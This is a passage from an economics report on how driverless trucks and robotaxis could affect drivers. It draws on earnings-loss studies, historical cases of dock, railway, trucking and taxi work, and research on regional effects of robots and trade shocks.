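The youngest men lost the most relative to their previous pay, but that pay was low and would have grown quickly. The oldest men lost nearly a quarter of what they would have earned over the next ten years, two and a half times the share that the youngest men lost over twenty years.

A training course that costs a year's income can still pay off for a 25-year-old who loses a trucking job and has decades left to work, but a 55-year-old would have only a few years to benefit. Older people also have more trouble getting hired. In the 2026 survey, 57.3% of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 had found work, compared with 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54.

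The 1993 version of the Pennsylvania study by Jacobson and colleagues reported a smaller difference, with losses depending only slightly on age. But most of the workers in it were in their thirties or forties, so it included few people close to retirement.

The oldest workers can lose the least when an occupation declines slowly. Swedes who were aged 49 to 60 in 1985 lost little, because most of them retired before their occupations had shrunk much. Those aged 37 to 48 lost somewhat more employment than the younger group, about half of it through earlier retirement. Losing a job may also harm health more in middle age than near retirement. Sullivan and von Wachter found large increases in mortality among long-serving men overall, but little effect on those who lost their jobs near retirement age. A 45-year-old driver may therefore be worse off than a 60-year-old when driverless trucks arrive.

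### What a pay cut from $60,000 to $46,000 costs

Suppose a driver earns $60,000 a year and has to move to a job that pays $46,000. This is a cut of 23%, about the same proportion that Viscelli's truckload drivers would have lost by moving to local delivery. Adding up the $14,000 for each future year would overstate the loss, because money now is worth more than the same amount later. Economists therefore calculate a present value, the sum that would make up for the loss if the driver received it today. At the 5% discount rate that Davis and von Wachter use, with *n* as the number of years the gap lasts, the formula is

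loss = $14,000 × (1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05^(*n*−1))

For ten years, the part in brackets comes to 8.11, and the loss is about $114,000. The table compares drivers of different ages who would have worked until 65. It assumes that the $60,000 would have risen only with inflation, and it leaves out taxes and benefits.

| Driver's age and what happens | Present value of the loss | Years of old pay | Share of expected earnings to 65 |
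|---|---|---|---|
| 25, and the gap closes evenly over ten years | $67,000 | 1.1 | 6% |
| 45, and the gap never closes | $183,000 | 3.1 | 23% |
| 55, and the gap never closes | $114,000 | 1.9 | 23% |
| 55, with six months out of work first | $137,000 | 2.3 | 28% |
| 55, who takes the new job but stops working at 60 | $277,000 | 4.6 | 57% |

Of those who work until 65, the 45-year-old loses the most money, because the lower pay lasts twenty years. This estimate is pessimistic, since the average man in the American data lost 1.7 years of pay. If the gap shrank by 5% a year instead, the 45-year-old would lose $127,000, or 2.1 years of pay.

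Stopping work early costs a worker more than any pay cut in the table. The $277,000 loss overstates the harm to someone who was glad to retire at 60 and had a pension, but many people who leave the labour force after a layoff would have preferred to keep working. The table also omits the value of shorter hours in the new job.

### Contractors and owner-operators

None of the American layoff studies covers self-employed drivers properly. The Pennsylvania study included only workers who had wages from an employer in every year. The federal displacement survey excludes self-employed people, even those whose businesses are incorporated, so it misses most ride-hail drivers and all self-employed truckers.

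For most ride-hail drivers, the layoff estimates are too high. Most app workers work only a few hours a week, and people with another main job can't lose two years' pay by losing their app work. No company dismisses them, so their situation is closer to that of workers in Sweden's gradually declining occupations. Full-time drivers have more to lose, and their income may fall within months of robotaxis arriving, far faster than in the Swedish occupations. They also usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

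An owner-operator could lose more than an employee with the same income, because the truck can also lose value. Suppose an owner-operator owes $110,000 on a truck that would sell for $120,000. If large carriers switch to driverless trucks and sell their old ones, the price might fall to $80,000. An owner who sold at that price would still owe $30,000 on the loan. For a 55-year-old who had been earning $60,000 after truck costs, the $40,000 fall in the truck's value would come on top of the $114,000 in lost earnings.

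Debt can also keep owner-operators in the trade too long. Someone who can't afford to sell the truck may keep accepting loads at any rate that covers fuel and the monthly payment, which lowers rates for other drivers. Truck prices might not fall far, because local work between warehouses and transfer hubs suits old, cheap trucks. But buyers for that work would pay used-truck prices, so an owner who had just borrowed to buy a new truck with a sleeping berth would still take a large loss.

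## What happened to transport workers in earlier waves of change?

Dockworkers and railway firemen could stop a country's freight, and when machines took over their work, most long-serving workers kept a job or an income. Truckers after 1980 and taxi drivers after Uber arrived had much less bargaining power, and many lost pay. In all four cases someone ended up worse off, though often it wasn't the person whose work had changed.

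### Containers and the docks

Before containers, gangs of men moved mixed cargo by hand, and a ship could spend days in port. Once shippers packed goods into standard steel boxes, a crane could lift a whole box and unload a much larger ship in hours. Bridgman (2021) calculated in *Why Containerization Didn’t Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* that tons handled per hour of dock labour in New York and New Jersey rose by 136% between 1966 and 1975.

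American dockworker jobs fell 86%, from 80,000 in 1967 to 11,400 in 1986, according to Talley's *Port Dockworkers*. French ports lost two-thirds of their dockworker jobs after work rules changed in 1992, so machines were not the only cause of such losses.

Employers saved much less money than labour. This table shows Bridgman's figures, adjusted for changes in the price of goods.

| Change per ton of cargo | New York, 1966–75 | New York, 1960–88 | Pacific Coast, 1960–88 |
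|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | −58% | −85% | −91% |
| Wages | −45% | −64% | −77% |
| Wages and benefits together | −14% | −31% | −64% |

If ports had been fully competitive, labour costs would have fallen about as fast as hours worked. In New York, they fell by only a quarter of that amount up to 1975. Dockworkers captured most of the remaining savings, largely as benefits. Employers' spending per hour worked roughly doubled, and part of that money went to men for whom there was no work.

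#### The West Coast deal of 1960

The dockworkers' union on the Pacific Coast gave up its work rules in exchange for money. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could bring in machines, lift bigger loads, stop handling the same cargo twice and use smaller gangs. The basic gang had nine men. For loading, employers had to add four more only when the men would move the cargo by hand.

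In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund would top up a man's pay if new methods cut his hours, but not if a slump in trade did. It covered only "present fully registered" men, "minus attrition", so a man who joined later had no claim on it.

Employers seem to have got a bargain. By 1966 the fund had $13 million left, and some 10,000 full-time men received bonuses of $1,200 each, according to *Mechanization on the Waterfront* on the local history site FoundSF. Growing trade probably kept their hours up. FoundSF criticizes the deal for speeding up the work and creating new divisions among the men.

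The agreement didn't mention containers, which hardly anyone then used in foreign trade. But it set a precedent for sharing the gains from new technology, and the West Coast union won a guaranteed income in 1972.

#### New York's guaranteed annual income

The East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association, fought automation much harder. From 1966, its enrolled members in New York received pay for at least 1,400 hours a year, or about 27 hours a week, whether or not there was work. A tax on containers was still funding these payments in 2005, according to the economic historian Marc Levinson.

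Shippers helped to fund the payments to dockworkers. Bridgman found that freight rates on American imports barely moved between 1967 and 1972, while containers were spreading fastest. A single union represented the dockworkers on each coast, so a shipper couldn't avoid it by using another port on the same coast. Robert Kagan of Berkeley writes that American dockworkers also captured more of the gains than Dutch ones did, and that Rotterdam's terminals were more efficient and cheaper to use. New workers never qualified for the payments, which employers phased out as the original men retired.

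#### What happened to the dockers themselves

From 1972, British employers couldn't make registered dockers redundant, even if the firm went bankrupt. *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017) used census records to follow 397 men who had been dockers in 1971 and compare them with similar manual workers in other industries. In 1981, 73% of the dockers and 67% of the other workers were employed.

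Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the guarantee in 1989, and employers made more than 7,200 dockers redundant over the next three years. Even so, the former dockers were about as likely as the comparison group to have work in 1991 and later. This is only limited reassurance, because the men in both groups were about 63 on average by 1991, and only around 40% of either group had a job. The records also leave out earnings. Dockers had earned about 30% more than the average man in the mid-1960s, so those who found other work could have taken a large pay cut that the data would not show.

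The guarantee didn't cover the port of Felixstowe, which within a few years became Britain's largest container port. Over four decades, more than 90% of British dockers' jobs disappeared.

#### The 2025 contract

American dockworkers are still bargaining over automation. City Journal, an opinion magazine, describes the East Coast union's president, Harold Daggett, as continuing a long tradition of resistance to change. The six-year contract that the union and employers settled in 2025 bars ports on the East and Gulf coasts from building fully automated terminals. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment only with agreed staffing protections.

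On the West Coast, by contrast, employers say recent contracts allow automation. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) told the Port of Los Angeles this during a dispute over one terminal. Air Freight News (2023) credits the 1960 deal with helping West Coast ports grow while resistance held back those in the east. Trade with Asia would have favoured the West Coast anyway, so this is weak evidence that resisting machines makes a port lose business.

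### Diesel engines and the railway fireman

On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the fire burning under the boiler and watched the track from the left side of the cab. The automatic stoker took over the shovelling but did not eliminate the job. The firemen's union supported it, according to *Labor Augmenting or Job-Replacing?* (2023), and working conditions improved. Diesel engines, which came later, had no fire to tend, and railways argued that on freight trains the brakeman, who usually rode in the cab too, could act as lookout.

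The union preserved the jobs for decades. A national agreement in 1937 required a fireman on almost every diesel locomotive. The railways tried to end the requirement in 1959. After four years of failed talks and a strike threat, Congress imposed arbitration, which it had never done in peacetime.

In November 1963 the arbitrators let railways eliminate 90% of firemen's positions on freight and yard trains. How a fireman fared depended on his years of service, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. the Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967):

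- With more than ten years, he could stay until he retired or resigned.
- With two to ten years, he was entitled to a comparable job.
- With less than two years, he could lose his job and receive severance of up to six months' pay.

Both sides accepted attrition and agreed that there should be no immediate mass dismissal, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, B. & Q. R* (1964). They disagreed about how many men to protect and for how long.

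#### How fast the jobs went

Railway firemen's work declined faster than the Harvard Crimson (1963), a student newspaper, suggested when it reported that railways would dismiss only 3,500 of 40,000 firemen. Firemen's total hours fell by 20% in the first year and by more than half by 1967, according to *The Effect of the Removal of the Firemen on Railroad Accidents, 1962-1967* (Fisher and Kraft, 1971). By then railways had shed 18,000 firemen, found comparable jobs for 1,200 and paid $36 million to people who left. If only 3,500 men had shared that money, each would have received more than $10,000, close to the annual cost of a fireman, so many more than 3,500 probably left with a payment.

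Railways could easily afford the separation payments. The companies saved more than $1 billion in six years, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel that President Nixon appointed when the dispute resumed. The payments came to less than 4% of that. Keeping the remaining 20,000 or so firemen cost much more, about $179 million a year.

Some firemen who stayed ended up in less desirable jobs, and the board wanted them to have another chance to choose by seniority. It also recommended that railways hire no more firemen and let the occupation shrink as people left. The union later turned the job into a training post, and firemen hired after July 1972 were expected to become engineers (train drivers). In 1985, 48 years after the union first won a place for firemen on diesels, another presidential panel recommended phasing out the last 5,000 or so jobs, again by attrition, the Los Angeles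 Times reported.

Accidents on American railways rose by 50% in the four years after the award, and the union blamed the removal of firemen. The board reviewed the evidence and didn't find it strong enough to justify bringing them back.

The most visible harm was to the newest firemen and to young men who would otherwise have started out in the job. Diesels also needed fewer stops for water and repairs, which took work from railway towns such as Caliente, Nevada.

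### Trucking after 1980

The change in trucking came from new rules passed by Congress, not from a machine. Until 1980, a federal regulator decided which companies could haul which goods on which routes, and carriers set many of their rates jointly. A new company couldn't simply buy a truck and offer a lower price, so customers paid more. The Teamsters, the main truckers' union, won a good part of the extra money for drivers.

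The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 opened trucking to almost anyone. Non-union carriers undercut the established ones, which then had less money to share with their drivers. The economist Nancy Rose estimated in 1987 that union truckers had earned about 50% more than non-union truckers under regulation, and less than 30% more afterwards. If non-union pay stayed the same, union pay fell by at least 13%, from $150 to under $130 for every $100 a non-union driver made. A recession in the early 1980s also weakened unions, but it can't easily explain why union truckers' pay fell relative to other truckers' pay.

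A driver whose union employer went bankrupt and who moved to a non-union carrier lost the whole union wage premium. In *Sweatshops on Wheels* (2000), Michael Belzer, an economist and former trucker, argued that drivers also lost out through longer hours and unpaid waiting. The number of trucking jobs didn't collapse, so a study that looked only at employment would have found little harm.

Congress largely deregulated the railways in the same year as trucking, which makes them a useful comparison. Railway employment fell by about 60% between 1978 and 1994, while average real pay rose by more than 40%, according to Davis and Wilson (2002). Some of that increase could reflect the departure of junior, lower-paid workers. But railway unions also had protection from new competitors that truckers had lost, because a new railway would have needed its own track.

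Deregulation showed that truck drivers can lose their wage premium even if their occupation survives. Non-union carriers undercut unionized ones in the 1980s, and driverless fleets could do the same to carriers that employ drivers. Deregulation also explains why truckers would bargain from a weak position today, with only about one in ten covered by a union contract. The premium survives mainly in less-than-truckload work, where carriers need a network of terminals and are harder to undercut.

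### Ride-hail apps and taxi drivers

Uber and Lyft also removed a barrier to entry, but with software. The number of self-employed American taxi and ride-hail drivers more than tripled between 2013 and 2016 and had risen more than sixfold by 2019. By 2022, Americans took nearly eight times as many trips by ride-hail as by taxi or limousine, according to *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall 2026).

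The best evidence on drivers who started before ride-hailing apps spread comes from *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024). It uses tax records to follow self-employed drivers who had worked in the industry in both 2009 and 2010, and compares cities that Uber entered in different years. The table shows its estimates for a city where Uber had arrived four years earlier. Earnings are after expenses, in 2015 dollars, and the second column leaves out New York.

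| Effect on existing drivers | Cities with no limit on taxi numbers | Cities with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving in a given year, drivers who had earned under $12,000 | +6.6 percentage points | About +4.4 points |
| Chance of leaving, drivers who had earned more | No clear change | No clear change |
| Annual earnings of those who stayed, lower earners | Down just over $600 | No loss |
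| Annual earnings of those who stayed, higher earners | Down about $1,200, or almost 7% | Down about $400 |

Income from other jobs didn't make up for these losses. Drivers in cities without limits also seem to have driven about 80 more miles a week, judging by the expenses they claimed, so their hourly pay probably fell further than their annual income. The mileage estimate is rough because not all expenses depend on mileage.

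Drivers did better in cities that limited taxi numbers, even though the apps had the most to disrupt there. One possible reason is that taxis had been scarce in those cities, so the apps mostly attracted passengers who hadn't been able to get one. In New York, existing drivers' earnings even rose slightly. The city required ride-hail drivers to take a course, pass an exam and register their cars as commercial vehicles, which kept many newcomers out.

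Tax records of earnings don't include the large loss a driver could suffer on a medallion, the permit to run a taxi. Its value could collapse while the driver still earned a similar income from fares. The data also end in 2016, before much of the growth in ride-hailing.

In 2018, Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey had found a somewhat worse effect on pay. They compared the 50 largest metropolitan areas and found that taxi drivers on a payroll earned about 10% less after Uber arrived, with no fall in employment. Abraham and colleagues object that this group excluded most existing drivers. In 2010 the taxi industry had about 42,000 drivers on payrolls and 163,000 who worked for themselves. The 10% figure also comes from a household survey, in which people often misreport their earnings. The tax records are better evidence, but both studies found that existing drivers lost pay.

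Newcomers to driving gained, including people who had just lost other jobs. Few laid-off workers turned to driving before Uber came to their city, but many more did afterwards, and the effect grew each year. Most earned little from it. The average newcomer in 2016 made $2,110 that year after expenses.

### Did unions shift the cost to people who were never hired?

The table summarises the four cases.

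| Case | Loss of jobs or pay | Protection for incumbents | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US docks | 86% of jobs, 1967–86 | Guaranteed income and benefits | Later workers and shippers |
| Railway firemen | 18,000 jobs in under four years | Jobs for life after ten years | Newest firemen, later workers and railways |
| Trucking | Union premium down from about 50% to under 30% | Weak once rivals could enter | Union drivers |
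| Taxis | Up to about 7% of annual earnings | Limits on taxi numbers in some cities | Existing drivers in cities without limits |

The dock and railway contracts fit the claim well because they protected specific workers who were already employed. The shift could be large. Suppose a port employs 1,000 men, 5% leave each year, and containers cut the number it needs to 400. Without protection, the port dismisses 600 men and then hires 20 a year to replace those who leave. If it must rely on attrition, it avoids dismissals but hires nobody for about 18 years.

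Over those 18 years, about 360 people miss out on a job so that 600 can keep theirs. Fewer than 600 miss out because containers would have eliminated most future hiring anyway. Employers, shippers or customers also have to pay for about 4,900 years of work the port doesn't need, so the people who were never hired bear only part of the burden.

Never getting a dock job was probably less harmful than losing one, as it was for the young women who never became telephone operators. People may also avoid a trade they can see is disappearing. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) studied drivers of horse teams when motor trucks were arriving. Its model predicts that employers must pay extra to attract workers to an occupation that is going to disappear, and that the remaining workers are fewer and older. If so, young people who stay away lose less than a count of the missing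 jobs would imply.

Nobody seems to have followed the people who would have become dockworkers or firemen, so we can only guess at their losses. Those losses could have been large, since these jobs paid unusually well for people without much schooling. The evidence that unions protected existing workers is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much everyone else lost as a result.

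### How driverless vehicles differ

Dockworkers could hold up cargo because a ship has to land somewhere and one union represented the dockworkers along the whole coast. Companies that send freight by highway can switch to a non-union carrier with driverless trucks, much as British cargo moved to Felixstowe. A deal like the dockworkers' looks most plausible at unionised less-than-truckload and parcel companies, but even there it would protect only drivers whose employer keeps its customers.

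Driverless trucks also leave less money to share with workers than containers did. Containers cut the labour needed per ton in New York by more than half in nine years. At Aurora's announced prices, a driverless truck saves 8 cents a mile, or $16,000 a year if it drives 200,000 miles. Even if the carrier gave all of that to the two drivers the truck replaces, each would get $8,000 a year, less than the $11,000 a year that Viscelli's truckload drivers would have lost by moving to local delivery. A union could win more if the price of the technology fell, or where drivers earn a large premium.

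Railways still needed an engineer in the cab after the fireman left, and firemen could train for that job. A driverless truck has nobody in the cab, so a long-haul driver has no better job there to train for.

Ride-hailing apps such as Uber made taxi drivers compete with more drivers, but they also gave laid-off workers a way to earn money the same week. Robotaxis take trips from both taxi and ride-hail drivers. A trucker who lost a job to a driverless truck could find that ride-hail driving, the obvious next job, was disappearing too.

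## Did regions recover after automation, and where would the loss of driving jobs fall?

American regions most exposed to industrial robots lost jobs and pay between 1990 and 2007. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost to robots. American regions hit by Chinese imports eventually had more jobs than before, but mostly because young people and immigrants entered the workforce. The workers who were there from the start never fully regained their earnings.

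Truck drivers live and work all over the country, so driverless trucks are unlikely to harm any large region the way robots harmed Detroit. The worst local damage would probably be in small highway towns that depend on business from passing drivers. Job losses from robotaxis would be concentrated in a few big cities, where they are easy to overlook among millions of other jobs.

### How economists measure a region's exposure

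Comparing places that bought many robots with places that bought few would be misleading. A local recession can stop a factory from buying robots, and high union wages can push it to buy more, so jobs and robots may move together for reasons that have nothing to do with what robots do to jobs. Economists therefore predict how many robots a region would get from the industries it already had:

exposure of a region = sum over all industries of (*s* × *R*)

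Here *s* is the share of the region's workers employed in an industry before the robots came, and *R* is the number of robots that industry added nationally per thousand workers. The table applies the formula to two made-up regions.

| Industry | Robots added per thousand workers | Share of workers, region A | Share of workers, region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | 40 | 10% | 0% |
| Food processing | 5 | 10% | 20% |
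| Services | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| **Exposure** | | **4.5** | **1.0** |

Region A scores 0.10 × 40 + 0.10 × 5 = 4.5, and region B scores 0.20 × 5 = 1. If the share of adults with a job then falls by 1.4 percentage points more in A than in B, the estimated effect is 1.4 ÷ 3.5, or 0.4 percentage points per robot. Real studies fit a line through hundreds of regions and adjust for differences in age, schooling and industry.

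Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, did this for 19 industries and 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents both live and work. They measured *R* from robot purchases in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics, so that problems specific to American industries wouldn't affect the score. They also took *s* from 1970, long before most of the robots arrived, and made a small correction to remove the robots an industry would have added simply by growing.

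### What robots did to American regions

In this research, an industrial robot is a programmable machine that can weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator. American employers added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that these robots lowered the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% in an average commuting zone, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots.

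Each robot eliminated about six jobs in its local area. Some of those jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, because factory workers who lose their pay spend less.

The national effect was smaller, at 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42% of wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot, because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods and from the profits. The national estimate is less certain than the local one. Comparing regions misses anything that affects them all equally, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate those effects with a model of trade between regions. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs.

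Exposure to robots varied widely between cities. Pittsburgh had about one more robot per thousand workers than Omaha, while Detroit had about nine more than West Palm Beach. At 0.39 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers, the gap between Detroit and West Palm Beach implies a difference of about 3.5 points in the share of people with jobs.

About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had left the labour force, so unemployment figures would not have counted them. Claims for retirement and disability benefits rose, and house prices and rents fell. Wage income dropped sharply in exposed areas, but other income showed no clear change, which is consistent with the machines' owners living elsewhere.

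#### Which workers lost

The job losses were concentrated in routine manual, blue-collar and assembly work, which mostly employs people without degrees. Graetz and Michaels compared industries across countries and also found that robots reduced employment among low-skilled workers, although they found higher wages and productivity overall.

Robots are still best suited to jobs that need little education. *How exposed is work to robotics* (2026) scores occupations by how much of their work robots could do. Jobs that need the least education score 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and those that need the most score 1.22 below it. Lower-paid jobs also tend to score higher, but this relationship is weaker. Regions with many non-college workers are therefore likely to have the most to lose.

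#### The trouble with car towns

The main criticism of the method is that one industry can determine the whole result. Car making accounts for 67% of the variation in robot exposure between commuting zones and has 50% to 90% of the weight in the main estimates. If car towns suffered for some other reason in those years, such as Detroit's carmakers losing customers to foreign competitors, the estimates could wrongly include that harm as an effect of robots.

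Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this by separating robots in car plants from robots in other industries. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment share by 0.46 percentage points if it was in a car plant and by 0.37 points if it was in another industry. The two estimates are close, though the second is less precise. They also found that the exposed regions had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived.

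These checks strongly suggest that robots did some local harm, but the size of that harm is less certain. For example, the employment estimates shrink by about 30% if the analysis doesn't account for the separate decline of light manufacturing.

### Why German regions did better

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used the same kind of exposure score for Germany and found that robots displaced factory work, but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Slow adoption can't explain these milder results, because German manufacturers used far more robots per worker than American ones. *Does robotization affect job quality* (2022) notes that the European studies it cites also don't find the fall in employment that Acemoglu and Restrepo found in the United States.

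Existing German factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer. Their plants gave them new tasks, and by several measures the new jobs were better than the old ones. Managers and technical scientists gained, while young people entering the labour force bore most of the harm, because the factories had less need to hire them. Dauth and colleagues found that some young people responded by choosing college or university over vocational training, a sensible choice for those with the grades and money.

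Müller and co-authors, who studied robot adoption and jobs in Germany, dispute part of this. They found that displacement was no worse for young workers than for old ones, and that the new work robots created helped young workers most. Employment didn't fall in any age or occupational group, though low-skilled workers moved in and out of jobs much more. The two results may be compatible, because young people can have the best chance of getting a new job at a factory with robots and still live in a region where factories hire fewer people.

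The German experience is encouraging for regions but much less so for truckers, because a trucking company has far less other work to offer its drivers than a car plant has to offer its welders. The offsetting growth in service jobs is more relevant to truckers, though a new service job in Munich or Dallas may pay less than driving did.

### Did people move away?

In a textbook model, workers leave a region that loses jobs until pay there is back in line with pay elsewhere. If that happened quickly, regional losses would be brief.

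Some people left, or never came, after robots arrived. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, compared American regions exposed to robots with regions exposed to Chinese imports. Both shocks drastically reduced factory employment, but only robots led to a sizable fall in population. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of migration were smaller and varied across versions of their analysis. In one version, an extra robot per thousand workers cut total employment by 2%. A smaller population accounted for 0.5 points of that, and the other 1.5 came from a lower share of people in work, so most of the adjustment came from people who stayed without a job.

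The difference between the two shocks seems to come from jobs outside manufacturing. According to Faber and colleagues, robots also reduced employment in other local industries, while imports didn't. A laid-off machinist can stay in town if there are still openings in construction or at the hospital, but has much less reason to stay if shops and builders are cutting jobs too.

Trucking looks more like the import case, at least in large labour markets. A displaced driver in Dallas could apply to warehouses, builders and local delivery firms, and driverless highway freight would not shrink those employers much. Mass migration is therefore unlikely, and the main loss would be lower pay.

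Rural drivers have a harder choice. A long-haul driver can live cheaply in a county with almost no employers while earning a wage that is middling by national standards. A driver who switched to hub or delivery work near a city might have to sell a house where prices are low and buy or rent where they are high. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that house prices fell in areas exposed to robots. A similar fall in rural drivers' home counties would make moving harder for owners, though it would help tenants who stay.

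### The China trade shock

The best evidence on how regions recover over twenty years comes from studies of trade, not automation. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) report that imports surged after the United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Places that made textiles or furniture lost much of their main industry.

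Imports replace a whole factory, including its managers and its orders from suppliers, whereas a robot replaces some of the workers and may help the factory survive. Comparing the two is therefore more useful for understanding what happened to places and people after the job losses than for estimating the size of the damage.

In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed American workers and regions from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, employment in the affected places more than recovered. The recovery came from young adults and from immigrants taking their first American jobs, and almost none of it came from former factory workers moving into other industries. These workers mostly stayed in the labour force and in the same places, but never fully made up their lost earnings.

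Autor and colleagues found that the share of people with a job also stayed low. This can happen even when the number of jobs is at a record high. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults and 60,000 jobs. It loses 5,000 jobs and later gains 8,000, while the adult population grows to 110,000. Judged by the number of jobs, the town has fully recovered, with 3,000 more than it started with, but only 57% of adults are working instead of 60%.

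Migration didn't help much. Both arrivals and departures fell in the affected places and were still low in 2019, although standard models predict that departures would rise. Workers who had started out in the affected industries also had slower earnings growth than similar workers elsewhere, and studies cited in *Places versus People* found the same in Finland, Germany and Britain.

A trucking town could follow the same path. A new distribution centre, with workers averaging 25 years old, might hire more people than the old carrier ever did. The county's employment data would then look excellent, even if a 52-year-old former driver nearby was working shorter hours for less money.

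### Caliente, a town that trains no longer needed

Caliente, Nevada, is the classic case of a town that lost its purpose when a new kind of locomotive replaced steam. It was officially founded in 1901 on a railway that came under Union Pacific's control. According to The Westerner's *Caliente is born, dies and revives* (2016), steam locomotives crossing the desert had to take on water about every 20 miles, and settlements grew up around the wells. Caliente's roundhouse, a shed where crews serviced locomotives, employed about 150 men (UNLV Special Collections, 1946).

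Diesel locomotives didn't need the water or most of the servicing that steam locomotives did. The locomotive maker EMD (1947) gave the railway a study of converting all freight, branch and switching work on its Los Angeles and Salt Lake lines to diesel. The roundhouse was gone soon afterwards. Nationally, the number of steam locomotives on railways fell by 72%, from 22,590 in 1951 to 6,266 in 1955 (White, 2026, *The Death Of Steam*).

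In *Death by Dieselization* (1951), the sociologist W. F. Cottrell argued that the people who had committed themselves most to Caliente lost the most. Homeowners and shopkeepers couldn't take their property with them, while a worker who rented a room and had never settled could leave without losing much. Teachers of a course on MIT OpenCourseWare use the article to ask students whether companies have a responsibility to people who acted on expectations the companies had created.

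Unions protected train crews far better than anyone protected the town of Caliente. A fireman could keep his job on a diesel even if it no longer stopped there, but repair-shop workers had no job on the train to keep, and grocers had no agreement with the railway.

Caliente survived, although The Westerner describes it as having "splendid ghost town features". Many other water stops vanished. One town is not enough to establish how often towns decline this way, and Caliente was an extreme case because one employer had built it around one technical need. But driverless trucks would remove a very similar need, since they don't have to stop for ten hours' rest.

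### Where the truck drivers are

The exposure formula can be applied to trucking by using occupations instead of industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already publishes one input, the location quotient, which is an occupation's share of local jobs divided by its share of national jobs. A value of 2 means the occupation is twice as common locally as nationally.

In the table below, the figures for North Dakota and Arkansas come from America by Numbers, a site that republishes 2025 data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The figures for Texas come directly from the Bureau and are for 2023. The last column assumes that each place loses one in seven of its heavy-truck jobs, the national share that would be lost if driverless trucks eliminated the 294,000 jobs that Viscelli considered exposed.

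| Place | Heavy-truck drivers | Share of all jobs | Location quotient | Jobs lost, and share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 11,870 | 2.9% | 2.2 | 1,700 (0.41%) |
| Arkansas | 32,220 | 2.6% | 2.0 | 4,600 (0.37%) |
| Texas | 212,770 | 1.6% | 1.2 | 30,400 (0.22%) |
| United States | 2,062,040 | 1.3% | 1.0 | 294,000 (0.19%) |

Truck driving is the largest occupation in North Dakota, just ahead of fast-food work. Even so, losing one in seven driving jobs would eliminate 0.41% of the state's jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute a 0.39-point fall in the share of people with jobs to one robot per thousand workers. Where 60% of people work, that is about 0.65% of jobs, and Detroit's exposure was many times one robot per thousand. Their estimate includes jobs lost in local shops, which the table leaves out. If every two lost driving jobs led to the loss of one more elsewhere,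 North Dakota's loss would rise to about 0.6%.

The table probably has the states in the wrong order. It is based on the assumption that drivers in every state do the same mix of work, but many in North Dakota haul oilfield supplies and grain, often on snowy roads, and driverless trucks are so far confined to the Southwest. Arkansas is home to large long-distance carriers such as J.B. Hunt, so the share of its drivers in exposed jobs could be far higher than one in seven. Arkansas Business' *Arkansas Truck Driver Wages Below National Average* reported that the state had the highest concentration of heavy-truck drivers in the country in 2022. The survey also counts drivers at their employer's location, which for a long-haul driver may be several states from home, so part of Arkansas's loss would fall on other places.

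Texas has the most drivers and the first commercial routes, but its economy is so large and varied that a loss of 30,000 jobs spread over a decade would be hard to notice.

Trucking workplaces are small as well as scattered. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 171,000 of them in early 2026, with an average of fewer than nine employees each. A carrier that stops hiring might remove three jobs from each of a hundred counties over two years, whereas closing a car plant can put thousands of people in one town out of work in a day.

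This spread protects regions better than it protects drivers. When thousands of people in one town lose similar jobs at once, they compete for the same few openings, house prices fall and local shops lose customers. A trucker who loses a job in a mid-sized city where few others do avoids most of that, but still takes a pay cut by moving to delivery driving.

The effects will also be hard to study, because a loss of 0.2% to 0.4% of jobs over ten years is small compared with a local economy's normal fluctuations. A comparison of commuting zones in the 2030s could easily show no effect of driverless trucks on employment, even if most of the displaced drivers had taken large pay cuts.

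### Truck stops and highway towns

Towns along the interstates could lose jobs even if no driver lives there, because long-haul drivers buy meals, showers, snacks and sometimes motel rooms. If the 294,000 drivers in exposed jobs each spend $30 a day for 200 days a year, they spend nearly $1.8 billion in total. At $150,000 of sales per job, that supports about 12,000 jobs, most of them low-paid and requiring no degree. On these illustrative numbers, the country would lose far fewer jobs in roadside businesses than in driving.

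The share of jobs lost might be larger in a small town. Suppose a rural county has 3,000 jobs, and 200 of them are in truck stops, diners and motels that get half their business from long-haul drivers. If driverless trucks replace 60% of those drivers, the county loses about 60 jobs, or 2% of the total. That is ten times the national share in the table, and it excludes any truckers who live there.

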